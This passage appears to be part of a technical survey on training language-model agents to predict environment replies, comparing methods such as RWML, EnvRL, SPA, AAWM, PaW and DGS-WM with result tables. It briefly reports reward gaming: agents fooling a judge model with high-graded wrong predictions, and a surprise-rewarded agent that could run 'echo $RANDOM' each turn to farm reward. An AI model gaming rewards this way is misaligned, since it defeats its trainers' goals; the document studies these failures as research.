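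| Environment | Imitation | With prediction | With reflection | Imitation, then GRPO | Prediction, then GRPO | Reflection, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 98.5 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 80.5 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| SearchQA | 45.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 | | | |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 | | | |
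| BFCLv3 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | | | |
| τ-bench | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 | | | |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | | | |

Some of these gains come from only a few tasks. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with 128 test episodes, so a gain of 5.4 points would be seven episodes, and the BFCLv3 gain is probably three tasks. But both methods beat imitation in all 48 comparisons, which cover every environment and all three models.

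Agents that had started with prediction or reflection kept their lead after the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, finishing 1.5 to 10.9 points ahead across all 18 comparisons. Without fine-tuning first, GRPO brought Llama-3.1-8B to only 0.8% on WebShop. The untrained model had solved none of those tasks, so every attempt must have failed in nearly all of its GRPO groups.

In the ActObs experiments, predicting observations did not help until after GRPO. Here it helped immediately, possibly because the extra actions provide new data, whereas ActObs only changed the loss on existing data. On ALFWorld, eight alternative actions at each of 21,031 expert steps added about 168,000 transitions. Prediction kept improving with more alternatives per step, while reflection worked best with two to four.

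This signal requires extra data. Someone has to supply the demonstrations, and the trainer has to return the environment to each expert state and run more actions there, which is easy in a text game but harder on a live website. The agent doesn't always choose these actions. For prediction on ALFWorld, the trainer drew the alternatives at random from the game's list of valid commands.

The replies also needed editing in some environments. Predicting whole retrieved documents worked poorly on SearchQA, so the model summarized them and learned to predict the summaries instead. WebShop pages were handled similarly.

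### Rewarding the meaning instead of the wording

A token loss penalizes a correct prediction if it is worded differently from the environment's response. For example, if ALFWorld responds that there are a mug and a tomato on the table, and the agent had predicted "a tomato and a mug", the loss treats much of the prediction as wrong.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) addresses this with a method called RWML. The agent reads the history and an action, reasons about what will happen, and writes out the next state. An embedding model then converts the predicted state $\hat{s}$ and the real state $s$ into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The reward is

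$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big) < \tau_d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the embedding model and $\tau_d$ is a threshold. GRPO compares several predictions of the same state and reinforces the reasoning behind the ones that came close enough. The agent learns from its own rollouts and needs no demonstrations or success labels.

The researchers give two further reasons for avoiding a token loss. It can damage the model, and it leaves no room for reasoning, because the recorded data contains only the next state. In their experiments, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to predict ALFWorld states token by token lowered its score on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for RWML.

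The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telephone support. Each is an average over three runs:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Token prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| GRPO with task rewards | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Token prediction, then GRPO | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then GRPO | 87.9% | 43.7% |

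RWML alone added 19.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.9 on τ²-bench, where it did as well as training with task rewards. Using RWML before GRPO added 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-bench compared with GRPO alone.

The paper also reports that, on ALFWorld, RWML followed by GRPO beats methods that use expert data, such as implicit world modeling, which scored 83.1%. The comparison is uneven because the expert-data methods had no GRPO stage. In the Early Experience experiments, the same 7B model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with implicit world modeling followed by GRPO, although the test setups differed.

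RWML depends on filtering its training data. The untrained 7B model chose an invalid action 43% of the time on ALFWorld, and the replies to such actions are mostly uninformative. RWML therefore trains a separate copy of the model to predict states and removes about 90% of the examples that this copy predicts easily. Without this filter, success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9%.

A control that rewarded only correct formatting reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, so practice with the format explains little of the gain. Learning which actions are valid may explain more. On τ²-bench, the share of tool calls with invented names or wrong arguments fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. A later audit of RWML-style training examines whether better prediction causes the gain.

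The embedding reward can also miss small differences that matter. Two tracebacks that name different missing columns are nearly the same text, so their embeddings may be close enough to earn the reward, even though the agent needs the correct column name.

### Working backwards from the change

An agent can also predict in the other direction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, add a task called inverse dynamics, in which the model sees the states before and after an action and has to name the action:

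$$L_{\text{ID}} = -\log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$$

If the terminal prints `order_date,region,amount`, the command was probably `head -1 sales.csv`. To infer the command, the model has to focus on the part of the reply that the action caused. A long web page may contain hundreds of details unrelated to the last click. Inferring the action from the reply fails when the action leaves no visible trace, like the silent edit to `report.py`.

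EnvRL combines this loss with ordinary next-state prediction during GRPO. Both use the rollouts that GRPO has already collected, so they need no extra actions. The added computation took 1.6 seconds per step, compared with 154.6 seconds for the rollouts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the success rates were:

| Losses added to GRPO | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Next-state prediction | 73.5% | 64.5% |
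| Inverse dynamics | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| Both | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Both, at a constant weight | 74.2% | 62.8% |

Either loss alone gave most of the benefit on WebShop. On ALFWorld, neither helped much without the other, though the standard deviation between runs was nearly 4 points. Wang and colleagues start each loss at a weight of 0.2 and reduce it to zero during training, which worked better than a constant weight. An initial weight of 0.4 removed nearly all of the gain, much as large weights did in ECHO.

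With the 7B model, the gains over GRPO were only 2.8 and 2.5 points. This model's GRPO scores on ALFWorld exactly match those in the Early Experience paper, including the scores for each type of household task, so both papers probably took them from the same earlier source. Differences in setup could therefore explain part of the gain on ALFWorld.

### Putting the true state into the agent's reasoning

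Games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, are hard for language models because the board arrives as rows of symbols. To address this, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL*, first add the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the text. They then let the model play and ask it to describe the current board and predict the next one before each move.

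The model often gets these descriptions wrong, so the trainer replaces them with the true boards from the game and fine-tunes the model on the corrected text, including the moves. The trainer then applies reinforcement learning with PPO. The loss still masks the environment's own messages, but the same information now appears in the model's reasoning, which the loss includes. The method is called SPA, for self-play agent.

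For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the pass@1 scores after reinforcement learning were:

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| PPO with coordinates | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

The paper's summary reports that Sokoban improved from 25.6% to 59.8%, but most of that gain comes from the coordinates. Learning the transitions added 7.1 points on Sokoban and 43.3 on FrozenLake, a game of crossing ice without falling into a hole.

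When Chen and colleagues removed the boards from the loss, the fine-tuning no longer helped, so its benefit depends on the states and not just on practice with the format. The knowledge was also specific to the game. An agent trained on Sokoban scored 15.9% on FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%.

### Writing targets from open questions

All of these targets describe a single step, and one step often leaves out information the agent needs. The traceback in the CSV task doesn't show that line 5 will fail too, so even a perfect prediction of the traceback wouldn't include that fact.

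Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, let the agent's uncertainty determine the target. Their method, Agent-Authored World Modeling (AAWM), has four steps:

1. In a step called self-probing, the agent writes down three things it believes about the environment and three open questions whose answers could change its next action.
2. A search looks up recorded transitions that bear on each belief or question, including transitions from other tasks.
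3. A language model reads this evidence, corrects beliefs that it contradicts, answers the questions where possible, and writes a short account of how the environment works.
4. The agent trains to produce this account from the current situation alone.

In the CSV task, the agent might believe that the table has a `date` column and ask what happens if a column is missing. Records of other crashed scripts would show that Python stops at the first missing column and that later lines can fail in the same way. The target could then include advice to check every column name before rerunning the script, which the agent could not have learned from any single reply.

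Cai and colleagues compared this with implicit world modeling, using the same pool of transitions. Both versions then had a brief imitation stage of 32 demonstrations, followed by GRPO. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Targets | ALFWorld before GRPO | ALFWorld after | WebShop before GRPO | WebShop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 74.0% | 4.2% | 59.4% |
| Next observation | 3.1% | 76.8% | 2.1% | 67.2% |
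| AAWM | 24.7% | 83.1% | 10.7% | 73.4% |

With the 7B model, AAWM's lead over next-observation prediction after GRPO was 3.4 points in both environments.

Predicting the next observation made the agent worse before GRPO here, although it helped in the Early Experience experiments. The amount of imitation probably explains the difference. Early Experience fine-tuned its agents on thousands of expert actions after the prediction stage, while the 32 demonstrations used here may be too few to restore the ability to act. Token prediction without imitation also hurt performance in the RWML tests. AAWM's targets are closer to advice about what to do, so they depend less on imitation.

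Removing the self-probing step lowered the ALFWorld result before GRPO from 24.7% to 18.0%, and removing the search lowered it to 19.3%. When the same language model instead wrote a lesson in hindsight from the same evidence, without the agent's questions, the result was 20.8%, so most of the gain came from having a model interpret the evidence, and the agent's questions contributed less.

The term "agent-authored" overstates the agent's role in the main experiments, where the agent produced only the beliefs and questions, and a separate 30-billion-parameter model wrote the targets. But Cai and colleagues report that the advantage remained when the 7-billion-parameter agent wrote its own targets.

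### Programming tasks that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, go further and let the model invent the whole task. It writes a small program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of the three parts gives three kinds of question. With the function `total` from the section on execution traces, they would be:

- deduction: given the program and the input `[4, 3]`, predict the output, 7;
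- abduction: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it, such as `[7]`;
- induction: given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

Deduction is the same skill that Meta's Code World Model learned from recorded traces, but here the model chooses which programs to practise on.

The same model proposes the tasks and solves them. As solver, it earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer, which Python checks. As proposer, it earns

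$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the solver's average success on the task. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5. Tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing. Those are also the tasks that would give GRPO no gradient, so the proposer learns to avoid them.

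This training used only coding tasks, but it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on mathematics tests by 10.9 points and that of the model's coding version by 15.2. The combined average for coding and mathematics was 1.8 points above that of earlier models trained on human-written problems. The method requires no task data, but it starts from a model already trained on a great deal of code and mathematics.

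Python guarantees that the answers are right, but it doesn't check whether a task is worth learning from or what the model writes before it answers. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning during this training, and they call for work on safety.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes text predictable

A model can also leave the target as it is and learn to think before predicting it. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train a model to write a short piece of reasoning $c_t$ before the next token $x_t$ of an ordinary document. The reward is the information gain, the amount by which the reasoning raised the log-probability of the token that actually came next:

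$$r = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

The denominator comes from a slightly older version of the model that predicts the token without reasoning. If that version gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, and reasoning raises it to 0.8, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Reasoning that lowers the probability to 0.1 gets a reward of about −0.69. The update compares several pieces of reasoning for the same token, as in GRPO, and changes only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

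The older version's weights are a moving average that keeps 99.9% of its previous value at each update. The average has to change or the comparison would soon be out of date, but if it followed the model exactly, the reward would shrink towards zero and could encourage degenerate reasoning.

RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on eight mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After both versions received the same further training, the RLP version scored 2.6 points higher. A 12-billion-parameter model's average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, mostly because of gains in science and general knowledge, but its scores fell on two of the four mathematics tests.

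These experiments used textbooks, papers and web pages, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to only one random token per document. The formula would work equally well for terminal output, where the model might usefully reason that the script uses `date` but the table has `order_date`. RWML already rewards reasoning in a similar way, when it leads to a good prediction of the next state.

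### What determines the right answer

The methods differ most in where the correct answer comes from and in how much remains unchecked:

| Method | Target | Source of the right answer | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit world modeling | reply to an extra action | the environment | summaries that replace long replies |
| Self-reflection | explanation and expert action | the expert and the observed outcomes | the explanation |
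| RWML | meaning of the next state | the environment | details that the embedding misses |
| EnvRL | next state, or the action behind it | the recorded rollout | whether the action was sensible |
| SPA | current and next board | the game | whether the move was good |
| AAWM | account of how the environment works | recorded transitions, read by a language model | the accuracy of the account |
| Absolute Zero | missing part of a program, input and output | Python | whether the task is useful |
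| RLP | next token of a document | the document | whether the reasoning is true |

A target that comes only from the model's own judgement has a basic problem. Suppose the model predicts an answer $x$ with probability $p_\theta(x)$, draws an answer at random from its own predictions and trains on it. The average update is

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = 0$$

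because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, the model learns nothing. If it trains on its most likely answer instead, it becomes more confident in what it already believed. A model that gives `date` a probability of 0.6 and `order_date` 0.4 would move further towards `date`, while the real column names would move it the other way.

SPA provides the most direct test. Chen and colleagues repeated the Sokoban training but left the model's own mistaken descriptions of the board uncorrected. The final pass@1 was 39.2%, lower than both the 59.8% reached with the true boards and the 52.7% reached with no such fine-tuning.

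Explanations can cause the same problem. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any outcomes and then trained on those explanations. Success fell from 47.3% with imitation alone to 25.0% on WebShop, and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. Self-reflection, in which the model does see the outcomes, reached 58.2% and 85.2%. It also mixed in the plain expert data, so the outcomes may not explain the whole gap, but Zhang and colleagues point to invented facts in the explanations written without them.

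A judge model isn't a safe substitute for a measured outcome, even when the judge can see the real outcome. When RWML replaced its embedding reward with a 235-billion-parameter judge that graded predictions from 0 to 1, the agent found predictions that earned high grades without being right. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model. Limiting the judge to a yes or no raised the success rate to 14.5%.

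Training on ungrounded targets isn't always harmful. In the AAWM experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning for each action without seeing any evidence, and training the agent on this reasoning raised its ALFWorld success from 12.0% to 14.8%. The larger model was 20 times the size of the agent, so the agent was learning from a stronger model's reasoning rather than its own.

Grounded targets can contain errors too. Language-model judges found the claims in AAWM's targets factually correct in 80% of the cases they checked, and human reviewers did so in 70% of a smaller sample. The agent still improved, so a target doesn't have to be entirely correct to be useful.

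## Which environments give replies worth predicting?

The replies most worth predicting are those the agent could have worked out from its command and what it had already seen. Program output usually fits this description. Web search results mostly don't, although predicting them has helped agents more than some researchers expected.

### Four criteria

A good prediction target has four properties:

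- The reply follows from the action. The traceback in the CSV task appears because the agent ran `report.py`, whereas the text of a web page existed before the agent searched for it.
- The agent can work it out without memorizing. After reading the script and the first line of the table, it could predict `KeyError: 'date'`. It could predict the third result of a web search only if it had seen that page before.
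- The reply is complex enough to teach something. If a tool only repeats its input, the agent soon predicts every reply and learns nothing more.
- It contains little random text. No amount of training helps an agent predict a process number or the time in a log file.

Prime Intellect set out the criteria on memorizing and complexity before its June 2026 experiments. Its July post, *prime-rl gets an Algorithms layer*, adds a criterion about the link between the reply and the agent's action. In a terminal, the reply is a consequence of what the agent did, while a search returns documents that other people wrote.

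*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) turns the complexity criterion into a filter. The team trained models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and phone apps, and found that many tool replies mostly repeat the request. Their filter compares the words in each action with the words in the reply. If the reply repeats at least 70% of the action's words and less than 30% of its own words are new, only 5% of its tokens count in the loss. A reply counts in full if at least 60% of its words are new and it is longer than the action. For example, `order_date,region,amount` counts in full as the reply to `head -1 sales.csv`. The filter needs no judge model, but it doesn't distinguish useful new words from random ones.

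### Forth against web search

Prime Intellect applied the ECHO loss in two environments that differ sharply on these criteria. In one, the agent writes programs in Forth, a language that models know poorly. The agent can submit code and read the compiler's messages, run the program on inputs of its choice, and search the Forth documentation. The tests that decide the reward enter the sandbox only after the rollout ends, so the agent has to run its program to find out what it does. In the other environment, the agent answers questions by searching the web and reading pages.

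Prime Intellect expected prediction to work well in Forth, where the output is complex but follows from the code. It expected less from web search, because predicting the results seemed to require mostly memorization. The experiments used Qwen3-4B in both environments. In Forth they also used GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. The table compares each run with reinforcement learning alone, on tasks held out from training:

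| Environment and model | Weight on prediction | Result on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Forth, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 1.0 | ahead in 500 steps of training |
| Forth, Qwen3-4B | 0.5 | ahead, with no overfitting in 1,000 steps |
| Forth, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.05 | signs of collapse after about 50 steps |
| Forth, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.005 | mostly ahead until about step 500, then a sudden drop |
| Web search, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | ahead, then a crash shortly before step 600 |

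Prime Intellect reports these results as learning curves, seemingly from one run per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

In Forth, the small model's training reward was about the same with and without prediction, but results differed on the held-out problems, which were harder than any in training. Microsoft's experiments with ECHO showed a similar pattern.

The larger model was far more sensitive to the weight. At 0.05, its Forth scores started to fall after about one pass through the 419 training problems, too early for overfitting to be a likely cause. At 0.005, it did better than with reinforcement learning alone for most of the run, submitted fewer programs with errors and used slightly fewer turns. Its scores then dropped suddenly after almost ten passes. Prime Intellect suspects overfitting but can't rule out a random crash. The run with reinforcement learning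 alone completed fewer steps in the same time, so it's unclear whether that run would have stayed stable for longer.

Size may not explain the difference in sensitivity, because the two models were also trained with different optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters) and on different versions of the Forth environment. A team that wants to use a prediction loss therefore can't simply copy the loss's weight from someone else's experiment.

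In the 1,000-step run, the small model went through the Forth problems more than 38 times without overfitting while predicting only the output of compiling and running code. When it also predicted documentation pages, training collapsed after about 600 steps, or 23 passes. This fits the criterion on memorizing, since an agent can work out what a program prints but has to remember what a manual says. The evidence is thin, because the collapse didn't occur when Prime Intellect limited the agent to ten turns per task. With that limit, the agents earned more reward in training but didn't generalize to the harder problems at all.

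### Web results were more useful than expected

On web search, reinforcement learning alone improved faster at first but got worse after about 250 steps. The run with prediction improved more steadily and caught up. With a weight of 0.05, it also did better than reinforcement learning alone on new questions, contrary to Prime Intellect's hypothesis that web results would make poor targets.

Prime Intellect's revised explanation is that web pages resemble pre-training text, which is complex but partly predictable. Later training may have weakened some of what the model learned from that text, and predicting web results may restore it. In early tests on 200 short Wikipedia passages, including tool replies in the loss made the model better at predicting Wikipedia in every environment they tried, with by far the largest improvement from web search. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed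 these predictions. The explanation is plausible, but a model that predicts Wikipedia better isn't necessarily better at searching. The successful run was also the only one in which the model learned to search within pages to a significant degree, which may have been luck.

The benefit didn't last. Shortly before step 600, scores on new questions crashed while the training reward rose faster than before, a typical sign of overfitting. Prime Intellect says this happened after about one pass through the training questions, but its figures suggest about four, since 2,230 questions at 16 per step make a pass every 139 steps. Either way, the crash came after far fewer than 38 passes.

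Reinforcement learning usually repeats its tasks many times, so this is a practical problem. Prime Intellect suggests training with prediction for the first few hundred steps and without it afterwards. In its July post, it goes further and recommends ECHO for terminals and GRPO for search, reasoning that predicting retrieved text would only lead to memorization. The June results don't fully support such a strict rule, because prediction helped with new search questions for several hundred steps.

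### Mixed transfer to other tasks

Prime Intellect also tested the Forth agents on web search, on the word-guessing game Wordle and on General Agent, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. For the small model, prediction had these effects compared with reinforcement learning alone:

| Test | 500 steps | 1,000 steps, up to 200 turns | 1,000 steps, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | better | better | better |
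| Web search | better | worse | level by the end |
| General Agent | worse | worse | better |

Wordle was the only environment where results improved every time. A player has to anticipate how the game will mark a guess, so practice predicting replies could plausibly help.

The agents apparently carried a habit of using search tools over to the web search tasks, rather than knowledge about environments. In the 500-step runs, prediction made them consult the Forth documentation more often, a habit that also helps on tasks that mainly require many searches. In the longer runs, the agents with prediction soon stopped looking things up, and their web search scores fell behind.

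Oddly, agents trained to predict the documentation consult it more. Prime Intellect speculates that once an agent knows most of the language, the parts it predicts wrongly stand out and help it correct itself, and that it no longer needs the documentation once it has learned those parts too. The company presents this as an idea for further work.

### How predictable are the replies?

A more direct way to compare environments is to train a model only to predict replies and count how often it gets them exactly right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, did this in five environments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on between 40,000 and 160,000 recorded interactions from each one and compared it with larger commercial models that saw only three examples:

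| Environment | Best commercial model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to web services) | 0% | 48.9% |

The model had the simulator's full starting state, including details such as the contents of closed drawers, when it earned near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. An agent carrying out a task doesn't have this information, so it would find many of the same replies harder to predict. The TextWorld score is probably too low, because the game can describe the same state in several ways and only an exact match counted as correct.

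Highly predictable replies also aren't necessarily useful for training. Once a model predicts ALFWorld's replies with 99.9% accuracy, it can learn almost nothing more from them. On StableToolBench, by contrast, training raised exact matches from zero to almost half, but some of that improvement may come from memorizing what particular services return.

Predictability can also vary within one environment. Li and colleagues let agents shop in the trained model's imitation of WebShop, then repeated the agents' actions in the real WebShop. GPT-4o's repeated actions succeeded only 56% as often as its ordinary attempts in the real shop. When the imitation began with real search results, this ratio rose to nearly 100%. The search results were much harder to predict than what happens after a click.

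The Qwen Team found the same weakness across a wider range of environments. They scored simulated replies on five qualities, and factual accuracy improved the most but remained the lowest throughout training. A model can learn the form of a reply and the rules behind it more easily than the facts it contains.

### Why cross-entropy magnifies random text

Even a useful reply can contain random tokens. In WebShop, each search result includes a product code such as `B07DKGJR74`. In one example from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, a model assigned the letters `JR` in this code a probability of about $10^{-12}$. The cross-entropy loss for that token is almost 28 nats, compared with 3.9 nats for a token with probability 0.02.

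The size of the update matters more than the size of the loss. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the gradients of cross-entropy and of the simpler loss $1-p$ are

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla(1-p) = -\nabla p$$

Cross-entropy therefore multiplies the gradient by $1/p$, which is 2 for a token at 0.5 and 100 for a token at 0.01.

This doesn't mean that the update itself becomes enormous. A language model first gives each token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the correct token's logit by a small amount raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. Substituting this for $\nabla p$ gives an upward push on the logit of $1-p$ with cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ with the simpler loss:

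| Probability of the token | Push from cross-entropy | Push from $1-p$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1.00 | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ |

With cross-entropy, a random product code gets almost the largest possible push. With the simpler loss, it gets practically none.

If every product code were new, the training updates towards different codes would largely cancel over time and leave only noise. But if the same products recur, the model can reduce its loss by memorizing their codes. Training on random text therefore wastes effort in a single pass and encourages overfitting when the same tasks are repeated.

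### PaW: a loss that tolerates noise

The paper's method, PaW, adds a prediction loss to reinforcement learning, as ECHO does, but with three changes:

1. It measures how uncertain the agent was about each action and predicts only the replies to the 75% of actions with the most uncertainty. Routine actions mostly bring familiar replies.
2. It applies the loss $1-p$ only to tokens with a probability of at most 0.2.
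3. It sets the weight for each group of attempts to $1 - \bar{R}/R_{\max}$, where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, this is the share of attempts that failed.

In the CSV task, two of 16 attempts succeeded, so the weight would be 0.875. It would be 1 if every attempt failed and 0 if every attempt succeeded.

The researchers added PaW to GRPO and to GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual steps. The table shows success rates without and with PaW, averaged over three runs. The smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters (3 billion for search) and the larger has 7 billion. The last two rows give the average accuracy on seven question sets that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia.

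| Environment | Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GRPO | 70.0 → 77.9% | 77.6 → 80.6% |
| | GiGPO | 87.6 → 90.4% | 90.8 → 91.8% |
| WebShop | GRPO | 60.6 → 68.6% | 66.5 → 70.5% |
| | GiGPO | 66.2 → 75.3% | 73.8 → 76.7% |
| Search questions | GRPO | 43.9 → 44.8% | 47.9 → 48.8% |
| | GiGPO | 41.2 → 44.2% | 45.8 → 47.5% |

PaW helped in all 12 comparisons, though the larger model's gains on ALFWorld were no bigger than the usual variation between runs. With GRPO, search scores improved by less than a point, which fits the view that retrieved text is a weaker target. WebShop scores improved at least as much as ALFWorld scores, even though WebShop pages are full of product codes, so random text evidently does limited harm if the loss ignores it.

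The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop. With GRPO alone, it solved 4.0% of tasks, because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. With PaW, it solved 62.2%. Nearly all its attempts failed at first, so prediction had close to its full weight. Later in training, the agent began to succeed occasionally, and GRPO could reinforce those successes. PaW added about 11 seconds to a training step of 505 seconds.

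When the researchers put ordinary cross-entropy back into PaW, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, both below GRPO alone. They attribute this to noisy tokens, but the weight is another possible cause. PaW's weight can reach 1, while ECHO's runs got worse at 0.1, and cross-entropy changes the model much more strongly than the loss for which PaW's weights were designed. Cross-entropy is therefore a bad choice at PaW's weights, but it might still work at a smaller one.

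However, the loss $1-p$ can't distinguish a random token from an informative surprise. If the agent gives `'date'` a probability of 0.02 after `KeyError`, that token gets a push of 0.02 instead of 0.98, although it identifies the cause of the crash. The researchers examined 1,000 of the least probable tokens in WebShop replies, which this loss suppresses, and found that 81% were noise, mostly product codes, and only 0.2% mattered for the task. The proportions could be very different in a terminal, where an unexpected error is often the most useful part of the reply, but the researchers didn't test PaW on software tasks.

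Another way to reduce the effect of surface details is to stop predicting exact tokens. Directory listings and search results look different in every code repository, even when they show the same kind of thing. *Antares* (2026), which trains agents to find security flaws in code, trains the model's internal representation of terminal output instead of training it to predict the tokens. This gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning than token prediction did, for every model size in the project.

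### Keeping what the agent uses

PaW judges a token by how predictable it is. A more direct test is whether the agent made use of it. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, do this with a method called DGS-WM, short for decision-guided selective world modeling:

1. The trainer splits a reply into units, such as the sentences of a document or the product entries on a page.
2. For each unit, it replaces the whole reply with that unit alone and computes the average log-probability of what the agent actually wrote next.
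3. It keeps the units that score more than half a standard deviation above the reply's average, and joins them into a single target.
4. The agent learns to predict this target from the history and the action. Targets that it already predicts well get less weight.

Suppose a reply has three sentences with scores of −0.8, −1.5 and −1.6. The average is −1.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the threshold is −1.12. Only the first sentence scores above it and becomes a target. In the CSV task, the last line of the traceback would probably score highest, because it best explains why the agent then looked at the column names.

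DGS-WM gives more weight to text the model predicts poorly, the opposite of how PaW treats improbable tokens. Adding this weight is safe only if the selection has already removed the noise.

Ran and colleagues compared the method with GRPO alone and with ECHO at a weight of 0.02. They used the same seven question sets as the PaW experiments. Single-hop questions need one fact, and multi-hop questions require combining several.

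| Model | Test | GRPO | With ECHO | With DGS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | single-hop questions | 44.6% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| | multi-hop questions | 18.9% | 17.7% | 22.1% |
| | WebShop | 37.8% | 40.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | single-hop questions | 45.9% | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| | multi-hop questions | 35.8% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| | WebShop | 43.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |

DGS-WM scored highest in every comparison, including 12 further ones with other models and training methods. Some of the gains depend on few questions. One of the four multi-hop sets has only 125 questions but makes up a quarter of the average. On that set, the small model answered seven more questions correctly with DGS-WM than with GRPO, which accounts for 1.4 points of its 3.2-point average gain.

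Ran and colleagues stress that ECHO, which predicts whole replies, sometimes did worse than reinforcement learning alone. This happened in seven of their 16 comparisons on search questions, all with models under 2 billion parameters. The models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gained from ECHO every time, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Whole search results may therefore be a poor target mainly for models with little spare capacity, which doesn't fit Prime Intellect's advice against using ECHO for search. ECHO also helped both models on WebShop, so cross-entropy can work there at a low weight.

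Leaving out the selection lowered the small model's scores by 1.3 points on single-hop questions and 1.8 on multi-hop questions. Leaving out the adjustable weight lowered them by 1.0 and 0.4 points, respectively.

Selection takes more computation than ECHO because the model has to score the agent's next response once for every unit, but it still needs no labels or outside model. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation. A misleading sentence that led the agent to a wrong answer would also score highly, and the agent would learn to predict it.

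### Prediction as a loss and surprise as a reward

Random text causes a more serious problem in research on curiosity. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber made the original proposal in 1991, which was to reward an agent for its prediction errors so that it would seek out what it didn't yet understand. But such an agent may stop at a television showing random images and watch it forever, because its predictions never improve and so the reward never runs out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy TV problem" by adding a noisy television to a maze. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

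*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) points out that the agent can also cause the noise itself, for example by pressing a button that turns the television on. This is easy in a terminal. In Bash, a common shell, the command `echo $RANDOM` prints a random number between 0 and 32,767. Even a perfect model can't predict that number with an average loss below 10.4 nats. An agent rewarded for surprise could run the command at every turn and collect the reward without working on its task.

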